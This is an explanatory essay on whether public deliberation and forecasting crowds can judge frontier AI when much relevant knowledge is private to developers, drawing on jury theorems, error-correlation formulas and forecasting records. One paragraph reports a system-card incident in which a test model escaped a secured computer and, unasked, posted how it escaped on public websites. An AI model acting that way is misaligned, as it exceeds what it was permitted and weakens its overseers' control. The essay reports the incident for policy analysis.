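# Can public deliberation about frontier AI work when the relevant knowledge sits in a few firms?

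## What must be true for many people's judgements to beat a few?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies build them, and governments are working out what rules those companies should follow. Many people, including some who run the companies, think the rules should come out of public deliberation, in which citizens, their representatives and outside experts exchange reasons in the open before a collective decision. Deliberation is a form of aggregation, as are forecasting crowds, expert panels and markets: each is a way to turn many partial judgements into one better judgement. Aggregation can only draw on what the participants know. This is a difficulty for frontier AI because much of the relevant knowledge is private information, which developers and their staff hold and outsiders cannot see.

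Dean W. Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) that democratic deliberation about AI policy is "simply impossible" if the public, and even many experts, have no idea what the largest AI companies are building. The two had disagreed about SB 1047, a vetoed California AI bill, but they agreed that the most advanced research had moved inside these companies, which rarely published it. Each company had said that it wanted a deliberative, democratic process to set AI policy. Ball and Kokotajlo feared that an ill-informed public might pass harmful laws or fail to act when it should.

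At least one developer accepts part of the premise. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* recommends transparency requirements because they could help policymakers judge whether further regulation is warranted. But "simply impossible" is a strong claim, and whether it holds depends on what aggregating judgements requires and which question the public is trying to settle.

### Knowledge in pieces

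The classic argument that many people know more than any few comes from economics. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by separate people. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty, an estate agent knows of an opportunity that will be gone next week, and someone in a factory knows that a machine is idle. Little of this can be captured in statistics, so a central board cannot collect it, however able its members are. Hayek's remedy was to leave decisions to the people on the spot and let prices convey what each needs to know about the rest of the economy.

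Hayek did not claim that all knowledge is dispersed. He conceded that suitably chosen experts may well be in the best position when the knowledge is scientific, though he added that this only moves the difficulty to choosing the experts. Frontier AI involves both kinds of knowledge. A few firms know how a model behaved in tests before its release, or how much of their own research their models now do, and nobody else can learn those facts from local experience. Knowledge of how the same model affects a classroom, a hospital ward or a small law office is dispersed in Hayek's sense, and the model's developer has no special access to it.

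Dispersed decision-making can work even when only a few people know a relevant fact, provided they act on it where others can see the effect. In Hayek's best-known example, tin becomes scarce and perhaps only a handful of people know why, yet users everywhere economise on it because those few switch their purchases and the price rises. A test result that stays in a company's files gives outsiders no such guidance.

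### Condorcet's theorem and the common source

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how likely a majority is to be right on a yes-or-no question with a correct answer. He assumed that each voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is better than one half, and that one voter being right makes it no more or less likely that another is. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right the larger the group, and its chance approaches certainty as the group grows.

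The effect is large even when the voters are mediocre. If each is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among three is right about 65% of the time, among eleven about 75%, and among 101 about 98%. With 101 voters, the average number of correct votes is about 61 and the standard deviation is about five, so the correct side loses only if its count falls about two standard deviations below average. An insider who is right 90% of the time is more reliable than the group of eleven, less reliable than the group of 101, and about as reliable as a group of roughly forty.

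This argument depends on voters' judgements being independent, which a secret ballot does not ensure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never speak to each other can still go wrong together, because they have read the same evidence or learned the same concepts and methods. Suppose that all 101 voters rely on one published signal, such as a company's announcement, which is right 60% of the time. They will all be right or all be wrong together, so the majority will also be right 60% of the time, even with a million voters.

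Real voters interpret a signal rather than simply copying it. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, built that step into the jury theorem. In their model, votes depend on the state of the world only through a shared body of evidence, and each juror has a better than even chance of reading that evidence as an ideal observer would. They proved that, as the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority converges to the chance that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below one.

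Adding jurors corrects for mistakes in reading the evidence, but not for evidence that is itself misleading. Suppose the evidence points the right way 60% of the time, and each juror reads it correctly 80% of the time. One juror is then right in 56% of cases, 48% from reading good evidence correctly and 8% from misreading bad evidence. A very large jury makes almost no reading errors, so it is right in about 60% of cases. It gets the other 40% wrong because the evidence is misleading. Dietrich and List use an example to show why the votes are not independent. An observer who knows that the defendant is guilty learns that the first ten jurors voted to acquit. The observer will conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit as well. On Condorcet's assumptions, the first ten votes would not help predict the eleventh.

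Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) replaced Condorcet's premises with weaker ones, under which voters are competent more often than not but sometimes face misleading circumstances, and proved that large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups". They compared groups of equally competent people, though. Insiders and outsiders facing the same question differ in competence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that adding weaker members to such a mixed group can make it worse.

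### How far averaging goes

Many questions call for a number instead of a vote: a date, a cost, a probability. Here the same limit takes the form of an equation. Let each person's estimate miss the truth by a typical amount σ (the standard deviation of the error), and let the errors of any two people have correlation ρ. One can then think of each error as the sum of two parts. The first part is the same for everybody and has variance ρσ². The second is the person's own and has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging n people leaves the shared error untouched and divides the variance of the rest by n:

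error variance of the average = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

Suppose each outsider has a typical error of σ = 10 and the correlation between any two outsiders' errors is ρ = 0.5. The average of a hundred outsiders' estimates then has a variance of 50 + 0.5, which gives a typical error of 7.1. With a million outsiders the variance is just over 50, and the typical error is still about 7.1. One insider with a typical error of 5 is more accurate than either average. If the outsiders' errors were independent, the average of four estimates would match the insider's accuracy, and the average of a hundred would have a typical error of 1.

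The loss can also be expressed as the number of independent people that a correlated group is equivalent to. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler give this number as n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ], where n is the size of the group and ρ is the correlation between its members' errors. At ρ = 0.5, a hundred people are equivalent to about two. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) applies the same expression to a panel of twelve evaluators whose biases are correlated at 0.9. The panel removes bias about as well as 1.1 independent members would, while the random noise in its average falls to 0.29 of a single member's. Its verdict is therefore much steadier than one member's but not much more accurate, which is a problem if anyone takes steadiness for accuracy.

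The size of ρ therefore matters a great deal. In the example above, the crowd can overtake the insider only if ρ is below 0.25, and at 0.2 it needs seventeen people to do so. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for the errors of human forecasters, which spans that threshold. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, lists higher correlations among experts, from 0.60 among managers forecasting a magazine's page sales to as high as 0.97 in sports forecasting. But these are mostly correlations between judgements, and they overstate the shared error, since two good judges will agree partly because both are tracking the truth.

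Spiro put 568 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus to three AI models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found a mean correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the formula, the three are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and any number of similar models would be worth at most 1.3. The models are now old, and the figure may not hold for their successors, but it shows that models from rival companies don't necessarily give independent advice. Spiro found no clear sign that the models had shifted the human crowd's forecasts on Metaculus towards their errors, though his test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated.

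*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026), a paper on teams of AI forecasters, gives a simple model of ρ. Each document has its own error, and a reader's error is the average over the documents read. The correlation ρ between two readers' errors is therefore the share of their reading that they have in common. If three readers share three quarters of their documents and each reads a different remaining quarter, the variance of the team's error is 17% lower than if all three read the same documents. If outsiders judging an unreleased model have only the developer's announcement and commentary on it, they share nearly all their reading, and ρ is close to 1.

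### A fact that nobody in the pool has

Someone tosses a fair coin, looks at it and covers it with a cup. A million people who have not looked then guess which side is up. Even if their guesses are independent, the majority will be right only half the time, while the person who looked will be right every time. The million know nothing that depends on how the coin fell, so they would have made the same guesses if it had landed the other way, and no rule for combining those guesses can help.

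Outsiders rarely know that little. They can test the models already on sale, follow a company's hiring and its purchases of computer chips, and extrapolate from past releases. Pooling these clues is worthwhile, and the resulting forecast can be as good as the combined clues allow. The crowd can also judge correctly how little it knows. "Fifty per cent" is the correct forecast for the covered coin, and it helps anyone deciding how much to pay for a look under the cup.

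Discussion does not remove this limit either. When people deliberate, they share their sources, so each judges from a wider base, but they still lack any source that no participant had at the start. Groups may not even share all the sources they have, since they tend to dwell on what everybody already knows, as Tausczik and Boons note in *Distributed Knowledge in Crowds*.

Adding the insider to the crowd helps little if every estimate counts equally. When the insider, whose typical error is 5, joins the hundred outsiders, the typical error of the plain average falls only from 7.1 to 7.0, because the insider's estimate has a weight of one in 101. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) proves more generally that a weighted average of forecasts gives the right weight to what forecasters share and too little to what each knows privately. If the organisers knew whom to trust,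 they would give the insider two thirds of the weight and the crowd one third. The typical error would then be 4.1, better than the insider alone, provided the insider's error is independent of the crowd's. The outsiders' estimates are therefore useful, but finding out who holds the better information matters more.

*Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* proposes asking people for their own estimate and for their guess at the average of everyone else's. The gap between the two answers helps the organisers separate private from shared information, even if nobody tells them which is which, and then combine the two in better proportions. The method still needs somebody with private information to take part and answer honestly.

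### Four conditions

Aggregation therefore needs four things. Someone in the group must hold the relevant piece of knowledge (presence); in the covered coin example, nobody does. People's errors must be at least partly independent (independence), because averaging doesn't remove an error they share. Those who hold a piece must be able and willing to pass it on, in words, votes or trades (reporting), and an employee under a confidentiality agreement may be neither. Finally, the group must be able to test what people report (checking), or it cannot tell an insider from a confident outsider, or an honest insider from one who misleads because they own shares in the company.

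The conditions can conflict, because disclosure gives people a new fact but also gives everyone the same thing to read. *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds* (2020) reports experiments on Estimize, a site that collects forecasts of company earnings, in which researchers restricted the information that randomly chosen users could see. The consensus was more accurate when the forecasts were more independent, and the site switched to a blind format in November 2015. This result is a reason to be careful about how and when people see each other's views, but it is a weak argument for corporate secrecy, because people who all lack the decisive fact gain little from judging more independently.

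Every method needs all four conditions to some degree, but they lean on them differently.

| Method | Leans most on | Why | Also needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd forecasting | Independence | The gain comes from errors that cancel | Checking: questions must resolve, so that good forecasters become known |
| Expert panels | Presence | A small pool helps only if its members hold the relevant piece | Reporting: employers may restrict what members can say |
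| Democratic input, including citizens' assemblies | Checking | On matters of fact, citizens rely on what interested parties tell them | Reporting: those who brief them must be free to speak |
| Markets | Reporting | The hope of profit gives people a reason to trade on what they know | Checking: a bet needs an outcome that both sides accept |

### Three kinds of question

How badly frontier AI violates these conditions depends on the question. Only insiders can answer some factual questions, such as whether a company has trained a model it has not announced, what the model did when staff tested it for dangerous abilities, and whether the published account left out a test that went badly. The general public does not meet the presence condition on these questions, and the people who do meet it often have reasons not to report what they know.

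Outsiders can answer other questions of fact for themselves. Anyone with an account can test how a released model handles medical questions. Economists can study how it affects wages, and teachers can compare notes on how it affects homework. Knowledge on these questions is dispersed, as Hayek described, and a large and varied group may well know more than the developer.

Some questions are about values, such as how much risk of a serious accident is worth accepting for faster medical research, who should bear that risk, and who should have a veto. Philosophers dispute whether such questions have correct answers. If they do not, there is nothing for a vote to estimate, and Condorcet's theorem does not apply. In either case, the condition of presence is easy to meet, because people know their own priorities. Hayek wrote of "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know", and a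 company's test results do not show what other people care about. Knowing more of the facts also does not give someone a good claim to decide alone. The philosopher David Estlund, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, grants that some people judge better than others, but holds that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so the people excluded by a rule of experts could fairly object.

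In practice, a single decision often mixes these kinds of question. Whether the state should let a company release a particular model depends on what the model can do, which may be known only to insiders, on how people are likely to use it, which outsiders can study, and on how much harm is tolerable. Even the wording of a value question can depend on inside information. If citizens are asked whether they would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, perhaps only the developer can defend that number. Citizens can still say what the highest risk they would accept is, and what evidence they would want to see first. Ball and Kokotajlo's "impossible" is too strong a word for setting such a threshold, but it is much closer to the truth for judging whether a given model has crossed it.

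## What do frontier AI firms know that outsiders do not, and for how long?

Some of what frontier developers keep to themselves becomes public within weeks, some takes years, and some never comes out. If the public learns of a model's abilities six weeks late, it can still make rules for that model. If the company never explains how it trained the model, the public must do without that information or rely on someone trustworthy who has access to it.

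The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts, lists information asymmetries among the main obstacles to managing AI risk. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems arose and how the model did in internal tests, but they keep much of this private. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than any available to the public. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, a figure that has been growing about 3.5-fold a year. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate reasons to withhold details of training data, such as security and intellectual property, but secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material.

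### An inventory

Developers publish some of their private information in system cards, which each describe one model's tests and safeguards. The rest reaches outsiders in other ways, if at all.

| Private information | Who holds it | When outsiders usually learn it | How they learn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities of unreleased models | Staff with early access, a few chosen testers | On announcement or release, weeks to months later | System cards, then ordinary use; sometimes leaks |
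| Training methods and data | The research teams concerned, senior management | Months or years later, if ever | Research papers, downloadable models, a rival's rediscovery, lawsuits |
| Results of safety tests | Safety teams, management | At release, in summary | System cards, outside testers |
| Internal deployment | Staff who use the models | Usually at release, if the developer gives dates | System cards, press reports |
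| Incidents | Safety and security staff, sometimes the outsiders affected | When one of them publishes an account | System cards, risk reports |
| Plans | Executives | When the company announces them or acts on them | Announcements, rumour |
| Pace of AI-assisted research | Research staff and management, who are themselves unsure | Late and in part | Company reports, redacted outside reviews |

Internal deployment means a developer's use of a model within the company, before or without public release. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers use models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. Anthropic gave its staff a first version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, on 24 February 2026 and published the system card six weeks later, on 7 April.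 Even then, only a small group of partners outside the company could use the model. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), since updated, lists Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as other models that their developers appear to have used before the public could.

This stage matters even if every released product is safe. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes it as "upstream" of public release. Companies use internal models to build the next ones, so choices that no outsider can examine help determine which products appear and when. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that outsiders also cannot easily tell how carefully a company checks a model before its own staff rely on it. Anthropic held a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, which it had never done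 for an earlier model. The public learned both facts from the system card.

Training methods and data stay private longest. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview's training data in a few sentences, as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. What goes into such a mix affects safety. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering the data can keep a model from learning about biological threats.

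Lawsuits rarely get this information to outsiders sooner. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) write in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* that people who challenge an AI system in court must show why they need to see inside it, which they often cannot do without seeing inside it. Courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of 24 proceedings over the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. General descriptions of a system are a poor substitute for access. When a court did open the code of a similar program, FST, an audit found that it left out some weakly informative parts of the DNA. Nobody could have seen this from the published method, and the omission overstated the likelihood of guilt.

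Outsiders learn of incidents when somebody decides to publish them. During a test, an early version of Mythos Preview broke out of a secured computer as instructed, then, without being asked, posted details of how it escaped on obscure public websites. Anthropic reported this in the system card. Such information can change a risk assessment. With a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour "low", up from "very low", citing recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

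### A jump in ability and its unpublished cause

Sometimes a company publishes a fact and withholds the explanation. Anthropic combines scores from hundreds of tests, most of them internal, into one index of its models' ability. To see whether progress has sped up, it fits one line to its best models up to a chosen point and another to the models after it. The index had risen steadily until Mythos Preview, when the second line's slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the first's, depending on which of three earlier models marked the break. Anthropic warned that the error bars were large and that the faster trend might not last.

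The cause of the jump matters more than its exact size. If AI systems have begun to speed up AI research, each model helps to build the next one sooner, and progress could keep accelerating. Anthropic's voluntary safety policy therefore sets a threshold at roughly the point where AI compresses two years of progress into one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached this threshold and that human research had produced the jump. In interviews, the researchers involved confirmed that the AI models of the time had given them no significant help. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence but also the evidence it could least support publicly, because the details of the advance were "research-sensitive". It gave outside reviewers more detail.

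The public can follow the rest of the argument only up to a point. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without any AI. Anthropic estimated that this less than doubles the pace of progress, because research also needs computing power, and that a doubling would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. Suppose the pace of progress is proportional to productivity raised to a fixed power. If doubling the pace takes a 40-fold productivity gain, the power is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.3. If the power were 0.5, a fourfold gain would double the pace. Anyone can do this arithmetic, but choosing between 0.19 and 0.5 requires evidence on how research inside a frontier company responds to extra labour.

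On this question, only Anthropic's staff meet the condition of presence, and only reviewers chosen by Anthropic can do much checking. The problem recurred in the autumn, when Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

### An insider's head start, in months

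In *How useful is the information you get*, written for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck estimates how much of an advantage frontier company staff get from all their private information. He compares a job at such a company, with the private information that comes with it, to a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise learn over the next n months. He guesses that the two would be equally useful to someone trying to make AI go well if n were 2.5. Company staff he asked gave a similar median answer. He is not very sure of the figure and would like somebody to run a proper survey.

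Buck's figure of 2.5 months reflects how useful the firms' private knowledge would be to one safety researcher. It doesn't measure how long that knowledge stays private, since some facts will be public next week and others will still be secret in ten years. Buck also talks to company researchers all the time and hears their rumours. A legislator or a member of a citizens' assembly usually does neither, so the equivalent figure for them is probably higher.

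Buck thinks the most important thing insiders know is how companies train their models to behave well and what goes wrong in that training. He considers early knowledge of the models' abilities less important, and secret algorithms least important, because most of what researchers know about the risk of misaligned AI does not depend on the details of those algorithms.

Outsiders' wait to learn about new abilities has varied widely. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4, the long first stage of training, about seven months before releasing it in March 2023. The work that led to o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, existed by November 2023, but OpenAI did not announce it for another ten months. For Mythos Preview, Buck counts one month between internal deployment and the published results, though by Anthropic's own dates it was six weeks. Some outsiders wait less than others.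 According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* records that companies released several models only to selected organisations in early 2026. A software company that tries Mythos Preview on its own code learns what the model can do with code, but not how Anthropic trained it.

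### What a fixed delay costs when progress speeds up

If outsiders see everything d months late and AI starts to improve v times as fast as before, outsiders are behind by d × v months of progress at the old pace. With a delay of 2.5 months and a doubling of speed, that is five months. Companies would have to cut the delay to 1.25 months, or about five weeks, to keep the public as well informed as it was before the speedup. If they doubled the delay instead, outsiders would be ten months behind. If the rates of improvement that Anthropic measured for Mythos Preview lasted, a 2.5-month delay would equal about five to eleven months of earlier progress.

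Public institutions add delays of their own. Bengio and colleagues note that major legislation typically takes years, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month. If a legislature needs a year to turn a briefing into a rule, and the briefing is already 2.5 months out of date, the rule will rest on facts that are 14.5 months old when it takes effect. Full access to the companies on the day of the briefing would reduce that only to 12 months. If a regulator has one month to object to a release, its information will be 3.5 months old by the deadline, and secrecy accounts for 2.5 of those months. Early access to facts about what the systems can do is therefore most useful to bodies that can act quickly.

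Buck expects the delay to change as well. It should shrink in the near term, because competition pushes companies to release models quickly, and OpenAI probably can no longer hold back a leading model for seven months. The trend could reverse if one company pulls clearly ahead, for instance because its AI systems speed up its research. That company would be under less pressure to release anything, and the gossip might stop too. Insiders' lead would then be longest when each month mattered most, and the public might weigh in only after the important decisions had become irreversible.

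### Is the gap small or large?

Most of the evidence for a small gap is about what models can do. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and study, have been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. An earlier Epoch AI comparison found a lag of three months. Buck takes the short lag as a sign that the leading companies have few important technical secrets. He adds that developers of open-weight models probably train them partly on the outputs of closed models, so the developers' methods may be further behind than their models' scores suggest.

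Firms also release new models often. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, Opus 4.6 in early February 2026 and Opus 4.7 in mid-April, about ten weeks apart. People also talk, and they take what they know with them when they change jobs. Buck often hears about one company from friends at another. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, lists similar pressures towards openness, including leaks, a culture of boasting and the need to earn money from new models.

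But these arguments assume that companies will continue to release their best models. Of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the point in the interviews, half expected companies to reserve models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. One described how a company could profit from this by training a large model, never selling it, and using it to train the cheaper models that it does sell. The public would then see new products regularly, but those products could still be far behind the company's best model.

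Companies may also withhold a model for safety reasons. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who believe that the gap between AI's power and human control of it is widening dangerously fast. If the employees are right, a cautious company would keep its most capable systems private, and the public would have no first-hand experience of them. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) proposes that no company should use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. That would let outsiders find faults before they carry over to the next model, but it would also give access to anyone who wanted to misuse the model.

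The public usually learns what a released model can do weeks or months after the company does. The delay is much longer for training methods, tests that a company chose not to report, and models it never intends to sell. An average such as 2.5 months hides this difference, and public decisions may depend on the facts that take longest to come out.

### What insiders cannot see

Employees of one company have little access to another's secrets. They wait for news of rival firms much as outsiders do, though some companies are good at tracking rumours about competitors. Buck has heard that OpenAI kept the method behind o1 secret while wrongly assuming that the other companies already knew it. Private information is therefore also dispersed, across a handful of companies that do not share it with each other.

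Companies also keep secrets from their own staff. Buck estimates that being a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outsider and the chief executive, but that can still leave the employee unaware of a good deal. Inside access also does not guarantee foresight. The public's reaction to ChatGPT surprised its developers, and the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 was better than most employees of American AI companies seem to have expected.

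Colleagues who have used the same model can disagree about what it can do. Anthropic asked 18 people about the strengths and limits of Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with them further. In the first weeks of internal use, staff had credited the model with several major research contributions. When Anthropic followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or of a different kind. In some apparent discoveries, the model had reliably carried out a human's plan. An employee who leaked the early claims would have misled the public without meaning to.

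Anthropic's judgement that Mythos Preview could not replace its researchers ultimately rested on the impressions of one senior officer, who had talked to employees and watched research progress. Anthropic considered this an informed decision but admitted that its basis was hard to set out. Outside experts with access to private data may disagree with such a judgement. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

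Insiders' errors are also likely to be correlated. People at one company see the same internal tests and talk to the same colleagues, so averaging the judgments of ten of them may be little more accurate than averaging those of two or three independent judges. A few insiders from each of several companies would provide more independent information.

### Where the firms have no lead

Developers have a much weaker claim to know more than outsiders about what happens after release. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between a model's test results and its behaviour in use. In one study they describe, language models that researchers had adjusted to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable versions.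 In another study, models that did well on medical tests gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in some of more than 300,000 real interactions. One model may serve hospitals, banks and schools at once, so its developer cannot easily track all its uses.

Companies have one advantage here because they hold the records of what users type. Bengio and colleagues note that a lack of such records hampers independent research on how chatbots and AI companions affect people. But the records do not show what happens outside the chat, such as whether a patient who asked about chest pain went to a doctor, whether a translator lost her clients, or whether a teacher stopped setting essays. That knowledge is spread among the people concerned.

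Inside information gives the companies no lead on questions of value, such as how much risk is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues observe that the answer may vary from region to region because cultures and political systems differ.

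## Do forecasting crowds misjudge AI because they lack inside information?

Forecasters make numerical predictions that can later be checked, so their record is a good place to look for errors caused by a lack of inside information. They have mostly underestimated AI progress. Secrecy may not be the reason, because a crowd can also misread public information.

### How tournaments pool and score probabilities

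In a forecasting tournament, a group of people forecast the answers to a list of questions with deadlines, such as whether an AI system will win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by a certain year. Platforms such as Metaculus work similarly but let anyone join. Each forecaster gives a probability and can revise it until the question closes. The organisers combine the probabilities, usually with a median or an average, and score everyone when the answer is known.

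The Brier score, a common score for yes-or-no questions, is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better. Someone who says 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. Saying 50% scores 0.25 either way. Squaring the gap rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes the probability is q but reports p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest at p = q, where it equals q(1 − q). For example, someone who believes 80% expects a score of 0.16 from saying so and 0.20 from exaggerating to 100%.

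Pooling helps when forecasters disagree. Suppose three people give an event a 90%, 70% and 20% chance, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.64, which average 0.247. Their average forecast is 60%, which has a squared error of only 0.16. The difference of 0.087 equals the variance of the three forecasts, and this is true for any set of forecasts, whether or not the event happens. If everyone gives the same forecast, the variance is zero and pooling doesn't reduce the error.

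When a crowd knows it is missing a fact, its forecasts will be vaguer and less accurate, but over many unrelated questions they will be too high about as often as too low. If outsiders do badly on AI because they lack private facts, insiders should beat them, and outsiders' forecasts should jump when a company discloses something. If outsiders are misreading public facts, their errors should lean in one direction, simple rules applied to public data should forecast at least as well as they do, and they should be able to improve without any new access to private information.

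### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people in 2022. Some were superforecasters, who had exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests, and others were experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked in four stages over four months, with rewards for accuracy and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

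| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the olympiad result is scored as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters get a Brier score of 0.955 and the experts 0.835, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by forecasting 50%.

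The experts seem to have led because they were closer to the industry, and at least one relevant fact was private at the time. OpenAI had finished pretraining GPT-4 by about August 2022, and participants could revise their forecasts until 31 October. Anyone who had used the model would probably have raised their forecasts for the knowledge and mathematics tests. But no company in 2022 had the system that would reach gold standard three years later, so insiders also lacked the decisive information on that question.

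The experts' climate forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters', which is another reason to doubt that inside knowledge explains why the experts did better on AI. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts who are optimistic about the technology they study will seem well informed if it advances quickly, but not if it stalls. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

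Individual participants also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such algorithms. Still, extending a trend requires no inside information, so forecasters who could not beat that method had not made full use of the public data.

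The four AI results are weaker evidence than they appear that forecasters tend to err in one direction. They probably share a cause, because language models generally improved faster than expected, so they are closer to one independent result than to four.

### Forecasts for 2025

A later crowd did much better. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website and newsletter, asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 took part. The group expected unusually fast progress, and half thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI compared the group's median forecasts with the results on five benchmarks.

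| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

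The crowd was nearly exact on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. Forecasters did not need inside access to get this close. Their worst miss was on Cybench, and explanations from a few dozen forecasters suggest two causes. Some had not extended the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because a model that does well at hacking contests invites scrutiny, but companies hid less than these forecasters expected.

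On FrontierMath, a company's disclosure changed the forecasts. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, and the best reported score rose from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. The overall median was excellent, but it combined these opposite errors. The announcement was also a poor guide in one respect, because the 24% came from OpenAI's own testing, and the highest score Epoch AI found for o3 was 18.7%.

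Forecasters underestimated AI revenue partly because they were given an outdated starting figure and partly because they expected too little growth. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, when the true figure by December was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. By this estimate, the outdated figure explains about 40% of the miss. The other 60% came from underestimating growth, which was 4.8-fold. Forecasters were also overconfident. Only 58% of the ranges they gave an 80% chance of containing the result did so, compared with 70% to 87% for the five benchmarks.

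Different crowds also drew very different conclusions from much the same public information. In August 2025, Benjamin Todd joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of forecasters, and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel predicted. AI Digest's readers had already predicted 40% by the end of 2025. AI reached 94% by September 2026. Both groups were outsiders, so a lack of inside information cannot explain the gap between their forecasts.

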